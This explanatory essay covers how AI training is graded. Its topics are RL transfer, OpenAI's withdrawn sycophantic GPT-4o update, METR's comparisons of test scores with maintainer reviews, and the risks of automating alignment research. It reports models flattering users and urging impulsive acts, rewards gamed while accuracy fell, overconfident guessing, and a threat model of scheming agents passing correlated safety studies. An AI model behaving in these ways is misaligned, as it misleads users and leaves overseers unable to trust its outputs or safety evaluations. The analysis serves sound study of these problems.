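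Experiments on planning and following instructions have had more mixed results. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models and found that most models that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other tasks. They then trained a larger Qwen model on mathematics in two ways. Imitating worked solutions cut its score for following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly, to 70.0.

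Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average percentage gain on other tasks by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement-learning model, this ratio was 29 per cent on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. It would be about 5 per cent without one conversational question-answering test, on which the model's score rose from 10.0 to 28.2.

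Cheng and colleagues later trained the same Qwen model on the same collection of mathematics problems, and did the same with a Gemma model from Google. The two models often moved in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

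Adding coding problems raised Qwen's planning score further, to 72.1, but lowered its scores for using tools and following instructions.

Huan and colleagues had reported a far bigger improvement in planning, from 10.7 to 65.4. The scores after training are almost identical in the two studies, so nearly all of the difference comes from the scores before training. A model can score badly before training because it doesn't put its answers in the expected form, and small changes to the test may fix that. So a large gain after mathematics training doesn't show that a model has learned to plan.

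Cheng and colleagues suggest that transfer varies so much because reinforcement learning makes a model favour the strategies that worked in training, which helps on tasks that need those strategies and hurts on tasks that need others. In 16 attempts at a question, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies before training and 2.66 afterwards. About an eighth of its answers after training used new strategies.

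Transfer between checkable tasks looks stronger but isn't guaranteed. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a model on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks and improved its scores on six other coding benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 points. But *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles and often made coding worse, whereas Yin and colleagues found that it clearly improved coding.

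On this evidence, hard-to-grade skills can improve without direct training, as the optimists argue, but the sceptics are right that the improvement is smaller and less dependable. Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so the gap could be narrower in the largest models, but developers can't assume that it is.

### What the answer key leaves out

Even when a program marks every answer correctly, its scoring can train a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, guessing would score higher on average only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent.

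Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave models factual questions. An ordinary 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same family and size, trained with reinforcement learning, left only 63. On questions that both attempted, the reasoning model was no more accurate.

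The answer key may not be the only cause, since a third model of that size, which had learned by imitating reasoning, left only 76 questions unanswered. Results were better for the much larger DeepSeek models. Unanswered questions fell from 480 to 81 with reinforcement learning, while accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5 to 34.6 per cent and the model's stated confidence became more realistic. Tu and colleagues conclude that developers should keep using verifiable rewards, but also reward well-judged refusals and report how often a model declines to answer.

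Researchers have found that some published gains from this training shrink or disappear in a fair comparison. Developers sometimes give the trained model many attempts at each question and the original model only a few, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the extra attempts.

A model's reward can rise while its performance gets worse. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide based on failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In such cases, Verma advises developers to look at each component of the reward separately and examine what the model is doing. When a model games a reward that combines correctness with other qualities, one fix is to reward the other qualities only if the answer is correct. Developers also need enough test questions. One of Verma's rankings, based on 36 samples,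 changed after the test grew to 500.

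## The 2025 ChatGPT update that users rated well and testers doubted

Most conversations have no single correct answer to grade against, so developers also train chatbots on how people rate the replies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after a trial in which users seemed to like the new version. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become **sycophantic**, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before the release, but they had no score to compare with the users' ratings.

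### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models with several reward signals at once. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. A model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

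Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but such changes can be harmful in combination. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the old rewards score an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference 0.6 points towards flattery. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores 0.4 points higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, so training makes flattery more likely.

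### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI first tested the model on fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. Both sets of results looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

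Experienced staff also spend time talking to each new model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, some testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, the testers had identified the fault and lacked only a measurement of it.

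The release process included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh numerical results from users against testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The decision is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight, because testers will sometimes doubt a good update. Suppose one update in 20 is seriously flawed, and testers doubt 60 per cent of the flawed updates and 20 per cent of the good ones. Only about 14 per cent of the updates they doubt would be flawed, so cancelling all of them would waste a lot of good work. But that risk is nearly three times the usual 5 per cent, which could easily justify a short delay to find out what is bothering the testers. OpenAI describes the choice only as whether to withhold the update, and doesn't say how often its testers' doubts had been right before.

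### Three days in public

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found behaviour that was more worrying, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act impulsively. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

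In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But the complaints that exposed the problem were also short-term feedback, and they arrived within two days. Users who complained described what was wrong with the update, while the trial had shown only which version users preferred. A focus on short-term feedback is a bigger problem for harms that may not annoy anyone at first, such as bad decisions or growing dependence on the chatbot.

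OpenAI said the restored version was more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the March version, one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y". The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Good ratings for bad advice

People usually rate an answer before they have acted on it, so the rating can't reflect how the advice turned out. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer advice that harms their judgement. In one experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. Both were GPT-4o, but with different instructions (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint). One treated the participant's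 actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other treated them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

On seven-point scales, participants who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

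In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each read one reply from a chatbot, though some were told it came from a person, and then wrote to the other party in the conflict. Of those who read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who read a flattering one.

Participants often called the flattering chatbot objective or fair, at about the same rate as the critical one. This helps explain why flattery can go unnoticed in simple ratings, since someone who mistakes it for an impartial opinion has no reason to give it a lower rating.

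These experiments measured people's intentions immediately after the advice, not what happened to their relationships. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The harm is clearer in tasks with a correct answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot for problem-solving tasks, and those with the less sycophantic one moved more of their wrong beliefs towards the truth.

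A bigger limitation is that Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, but tested no neutral chatbot. Their results show that people prefer an adviser who takes their side to one who criticises them, but not that making an ordinary chatbot more flattering would raise its ratings.

### Do users want more flattery?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary chatbot in their comparison. They gave GPT-5.4-mini three different sets of instructions and also used it without any. In a separate test of accuracy, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. They rated it on five-point scales:

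| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9 per cent | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6 per cent | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Told to be mildly sycophantic | 44.7 per cent | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 8.7 per cent | +0.81 | +0.52 |

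Users rated the accuracy-first version clearly lower, but they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already fairly sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time on three sets of opinion questions with two possible answers.

Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so users may have disliked its manner more than its honesty. In their second experiment, 198 people used the same four versions to improve emails they had written. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly, which suggests that sycophancy may do little harm on an easy task.

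*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the idea that users want ever more flattery. Its 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as choosing investments or sharing money with a stranger. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, others to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest decided alone.

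The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

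These results make it less clear why the April update did well in its trial. Users may have liked its flattery, or they may have liked other improvements and put up with the flattery. Naveed and Fain found that users rated the ordinary chatbot above a less agreeable one, but neither study found that users rated a more sycophantic chatbot above the ordinary one. A reward based on users' ratings could still teach a model to avoid disagreement, even if most users don't want a chatbot that overpraises every idea.

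### Gaming or displacement?

The training failure looks like ordinary gaming of ratings, and displacement doesn't add much to that explanation. Ratings were a proxy for good answers, and a model can raise them by being agreeable without being more helpful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) supports this reading by defining sycophancy as the exploitation of quirks in human evaluators. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff reached a similar conclusion, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

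Gaming is a weaker explanation for the release decision. Even if users' ratings had accurately measured how much they liked the model, OpenAI would have needed to consider whether it gave honest advice. The company had tests for many other qualities, but it had not yet made its research on problems such as emotional reliance part of the release process. OpenAI therefore gave little weight to a quality that nobody had scored, much as people in cases of displacement put too little effort into work that is hard to grade.

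However, sycophancy wasn't especially hard to grade. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for it in 2022. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people could easily distinguish highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones when asked directly. The average ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations, which means that a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of a less sycophantic chatbot about 95 per cent of the time, if both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width. The chatbots were designed to differ, so a subtle change would be harder to detect, but OpenAI could have measured at least part of what its testers had noticed.

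The choice of which version to restore is a better example of displacement, if the New York Times account is right. The March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding were presumably real rather than the result of gaming a test. OpenAI accepted some sycophancy to keep them. That may have been a reasonable trade, but the company had precise scores for the gains and no release test for sycophancy.

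### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other tests and trials. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback. Its most ambitious promise was to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial results looked good. Unlike a sycophancy test, this could also help with problems that nobody has learned to measure.

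There is good evidence that OpenAI made progress on sycophancy itself. In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses became 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones.

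If similar graders judged the training and the results, part of this apparent improvement could be flattery that the graders no longer recognise. But outside researchers found GPT-5 safer in conversations about mental health. A Stanford psychiatrist who helped compare the models told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

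OpenAI said in its August report that emotional dependence on the chatbot was particularly hard to measure. In October, the company added tests for this dependence after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

Users' approval continued to influence the product. Some complained that GPT-5 was cold. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, quotes a notice in which the company said it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" and that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI could now check whether a friendlier model was more sycophantic, which it couldn't do in April. But in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

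In September 2026 OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI was therefore willing to stop a launch over a model's behavior. But this time the testers had scores to support them, so the decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would now delay a popular model only because testers felt it was slightly off.

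## Code and research tasks scored by tests and by experts

When OpenAI's testers doubted the April update, there was no record of how often such doubts had been right. In software, human judgments are easier to compare with automated scores, because a program and an expert can grade the same piece of work.

A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits a **patch**, a set of edits to its code. Automated tests check whether the edited program behaves correctly. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the patch into the official code. They also want the patch to be documented, readable and easy to build on, which tests rarely measure.

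### Eighteen tasks in two projects

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares grading by tests with grading by experts on 18 real programming tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, drew 15 tasks from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, both large open-source projects. Each task had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours.

The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with basic tools for viewing and editing files. It couldn't see the tests, which the original developers had written for their own solutions. About 38 per cent of its runs passed all the tests, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 57 per cent.

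In one task, the agent had to write a function that extracts part of a text and treats each emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. One of the tests uses tulip, pizza and pointing-hand emoji and checks that the function extracts only the pizza. Such a test can catch a function that returns half an emoji, but it can't detect missing documentation.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, each from a different task, and judged that none was ready to merge. Every submission had at least three of these five kinds of problem:

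| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Formatting errors | 73 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Other poor code quality | 64 per cent | 50 per cent |

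Leaving aside problems with the main function, submissions that passed the tests had about as many problems as those that failed. But there were so few submissions that even a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed.

The small sample also makes it less striking that none was ready to merge, since only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Four passing submissions chosen at random would include no ready ones about 6 per cent of the time if half of all passing submissions were ready, and about 20 per cent of the time if a third were.

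METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the four patches that passed the tests, and at least 15 minutes for each. That average is about a third of the time the original developers took, so an agent's unfinished patch could still be useful. But the estimates are rough, and METR's staff made them by comparing each patch with the human-written one, without asking the original developers.

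The repairs may help explain why AI tools, surprisingly, slowed down experienced open-source developers in an earlier METR experiment. METR took the 18 tasks from that experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 per cent of them, similar to its earlier success rate of about half on benchmark tasks that take people an hour. The tasks therefore don't seem to have been unusually hard for it, at least as measured by tests.

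Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a smaller project might have accepted more of the patches. METR also used a simple agent and suggests that instructions with good examples from each project could have helped.

### Maintainers review 296 AI patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Automated tests determine a model's score. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the problems, along with 47 patches by human programmers. They did not know who or what had written each patch. The AI patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

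METR used the 47 human patches to check the maintainers' judgements. The projects had already merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. Maintainers can disagree about matters such as style, so one may reject a patch that another would merge. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted for 34 per cent of the problems received an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

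After this adjustment, the tests' scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers', compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that an average model passed the tests on a little under 60 per cent of problems, while maintainers would have merged its patches for a little over 20 per cent, or about a third after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

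The adjustment corrects for good patches that maintainers wrongly reject, but not for bad patches that they wrongly accept. If maintainers accept 40 per cent of the AI patches that pass the tests, dividing by 0.68 gives an estimate that 59 per cent of those patches are good. But if maintainers also accept 10 per cent of the bad patches, the true figure is 52 per cent.

The 68 per cent is also uncertain because it comes from just 47 patches, and METR's published margins of error leave out this uncertainty. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 81 per cent. Using those limits would make the gap roughly 16 or 30 points, and even 16 points is substantial.

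METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches from 27 problems. They found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid patch, so the assumption probably makes little difference.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had graded those patches wrongly. Other rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These resemble the earlier example of a coding system that spends too little effort on readability. The tests may have correctly measured whether the code worked, but the maintainers also cared about how it was written.

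### Is the gap growing?

The tests' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' adjusted scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so this could easily be chance. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap weak.

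Even a clear increase in the gap between test pass rates and acceptance rates would be hard to interpret, because the gap can widen while a patch that passes the tests remains just as likely to be good. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and the newest on 63. If 60 per cent of passing patches had been acceptable throughout, the gap would have grown from 13 to 27 percentage points, or about 11 points a year, slightly more than METR found.

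METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested came out in September 2025, and many Anthropic staff have since come to consider Claude's code about as good as human code.

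In the study, METR found that the gain from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure. Hard-to-grade qualities can therefore improve, although it took maintainers' judgements to show this.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR is best known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates the expert's time for each task and then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If the horizon is *h*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

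P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and *b* equal to 1, a model would complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks.

METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 of them took an expert eight hours or longer. In November, Kinniment and other METR researchers added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

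METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. They have since doubled about every four months, or eightfold in a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the November study found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

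The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

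One judgement task in the November study was to design a new evaluation of AI models, which METR's researchers then scored. An AI system can get quick feedback on whether an evaluation's code runs, but it is much harder to establish whether the evaluation measures something important and whether its results would change anyone's mind.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both reports could be true if METR's bar was lower than the standard for evaluations its staff would use. METR's ratings are more informative than a count of useful evaluations because they show improvement that a count of zero would hide.

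In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created and which METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI describes LMCA as a collection of 560 short texts that each take a position on subjects such as decision theory and AI safety, with 1,461 arguments against them.

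Experts may never agree on the right answer to such questions, but they can still judge how good an objection is. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), experts rate how central the disputed point is to the text and how successfully the objection attacks it. They also rate the objection's correctness, clarity and overall quality, and how much of it is irrelevant. A model rates the objections' overall quality too, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'.

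LMCA has 2,140 expert ratings, too few for half of its arguments to have more than one. A single rating partly reflects that expert's tastes, so even an excellent model can't get a perfect score. Suppose any two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.6, and their differences are random. A model that had learned exactly what experts have in common would then score about 0.77, while a human expert would score 0.6. Disagreement among experts is therefore unlikely to explain why the models did worse than people, if METR scored both in the same way.

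Some less formal evidence also suggests that models have trouble deciding what matters. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR did not report how often this happened.

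### Which tasks get into benchmarks

The March study was about grading only part of a task, but a benchmark can also mislead by leaving out whole tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring biases benchmarks toward tasks that are less messy than real work, even in computer science.

Suppose a program can grade 30 per cent of the work in a job, and a new model raises the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent on that work but only from 20 to 30 per cent on the rest. Success on the whole job rises from 26 to 45 per cent, a gain of 19 points. But if a program can grade 90 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark, the benchmark score rises from 38 to 75 per cent, a gain of 37 points. That is almost twice the real improvement, even though every grade is correct.

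Giving more weight to the fuzzy tasks would correct this only if the benchmark includes a fair sample of them. Designers may include the ones that are easiest to describe and score. Even METR's August study, which used real tasks, included only those for which the original developers had written tests. METR notes that such tasks may have clearer goals than most programming work.

Company data also suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original collection. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks that involved inference (running finished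 models). Tests can often check code, so ease of grading doesn't fully explain which tasks are hard for agents.

Naam estimates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The direction of the difference is consistent with OpenAI's report, but its size is much less certain, because Naam converted scores on a broader index into time horizons instead of measuring both on the same tasks, and because employees may give AI agents some tasks that nobody could complete.

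### Partial progress on a research task

Benchmarks may overstate progress on work in general, but a pass-or-fail judgement can also hide progress on difficult work. In 2026 a researcher asked 12 models, spanning about three years of development, to reproduce the same experiment from *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

In the experiment, a small neural network has to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both choose pixels by searching ahead through possible moves. To reproduce the experiment, a model had to train the network and program the game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each of a model's three attempts met.

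GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-3.5 could set up a network to recognise digits, but it either failed to train the network on only a few pixels or made other basic mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo often left the hardest parts blank. One of o1's attempts was the first to include a proper search and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but still made subtle errors, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the lying debater cooperate with the honest one.

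Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, after which most succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but a pass-or-fail grade would make the progress look like a sudden breakthrough.

This pattern can follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has the same chance of meeting each of 14 requirements, and success on one doesn't affect the others. If that chance is 80 per cent, an average attempt meets about 11 requirements, but only 4 per cent of attempts meet all 14. At 95 per cent, the average rises only to about 13, but 49 per cent of attempts meet all 14. METR's judgement that none of its 15 submissions was ready to merge may have hidden similar progress, because any serious problem was enough for rejection.

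The researcher also argues that this task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, because early attempts were so bad that a checker would have scored almost all of them the same. A model trained with GRPO, for example, would have learned nothing from attempts with identical scores. Once models could produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. Some tasks that seem hard to grade today may become gradable because models get better at them.

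But this is one task, and the researcher could write 14 requirements for it because a reproduction has a known result. A new research question often has no such list, and experts may disagree about what belongs on it. The test is good evidence that pass-or-fail grades can hide progress, but only weak evidence that models are steadily improving at choosing which experiments are worth running.

### Did training on tests cause the gap?

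METR suggested in August 2025 that rewarding models for passing tests during training might lead them to write code that maintainers reject, but none of its three studies tested this. Maintainers apply more criteria than the tests do, so they would reject some of almost any programmer's patches that pass the tests, however that programmer learned to code. A skilled human who was new to a project, and had one attempt and no feedback, might also write a working patch that ignored its conventions.

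In the March study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker. Models with similar test results can therefore differ considerably in qualities the tests don't measure. Differences in training could explain this, but so could differences in how each model responded to the instructions.

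A researcher could find out whether rewarding only test results makes a model's code worse by training two copies of the model on the same programming problems. One copy would earn rewards only for passing tests, and the other would also earn them for code quality as judged by maintainers. If the first copy's code became less readable than it was before training, the test-only reward would have done harm. If its code stayed as readable while passing more tests, the gap between test performance and quality would have grown without any loss of quality. The second copy would show how much better the code could have been with both rewards.

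The same uncertainty applies to judging philosophical arguments. Models may do worse than people because they have had little training on such work, or because it is harder to learn. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* found that generally more capable models tended to score better on it, which suggests that progress elsewhere partly carries over. However, letting models reason at length before answering didn't usually help.

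METR's August report suggests that the gap between test scores and expert judgments may or may not last, depending on whether model judges can replace tests as a source of training rewards. If these judges can reliably reward documentation, readability and good arguments, developers could train models directly on these qualities, and the gap would be less likely to last.

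## Using AI to automate AI research and alignment research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research. Much of that research is easy to grade because a new training method usually has to raise a benchmark score, and a program can check whether it does. **Alignment research** is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to tell whether they do. Some of it can be scored too, but nobody has a score for its most important question, whether a powerful new system is safe to use. Research that makes models more capable may therefore speed up much more than research that shows whether they are safe.

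In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that automating AI research looks like "a recipe for disaster" if safety needs a lot of work that still depends on slow, scarce humans. Even if alignment researchers worked as hard as ever and got faster, they could have less time to study each new model before the next one arrives.

### Why safety research may be harder to automate

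*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps humans study the next. The humans and agents together estimate the probability that the next agent is not **scheming**, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce a confident but badly wrong estimate even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

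They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Fuzzy tasks are a problem only when human judgement on them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in an aether that carried light waves, without good evidence for it. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is reliable. People can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to define what a bus looks like.

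The next premise is that researchers can study safety only through proxies. They can't put a powerful AI system where it could do serious harm to see what it does, so they test its honesty, look for warning signs in its internal workings, or experiment on weaker models. Someone then has to decide what the results imply about the real system, a fuzzy task that people may get badly wrong. Capability researchers have an easier time because they usually measure something close to what they want to improve.

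Researchers must also combine many results into one estimate, which is difficult when the results could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a new agent is scheming, and ten studies test it. A safe agent always passes, and a scheming one passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent and the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every study. The chance that the agent is scheming after passing all ten is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher. A thousand more studies based on the same theory would barely change it.

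None of the ten studies contains a mistake, so checking them one by one would not reveal the problem. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots.

Their remaining premise is that training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose human researchers write 100 papers containing 20 serious errors, and reviewers catch 15. A developer then trains agents to write papers that pass review. If the training removes only the errors that reviewers catch, the agents' 100 papers contain five errors, and reviewers miss all of them. The human papers also have five errors left after review, so the agents' research is no worse. But because reviewers find no errors in the agents' papers, they might conclude that there are none.

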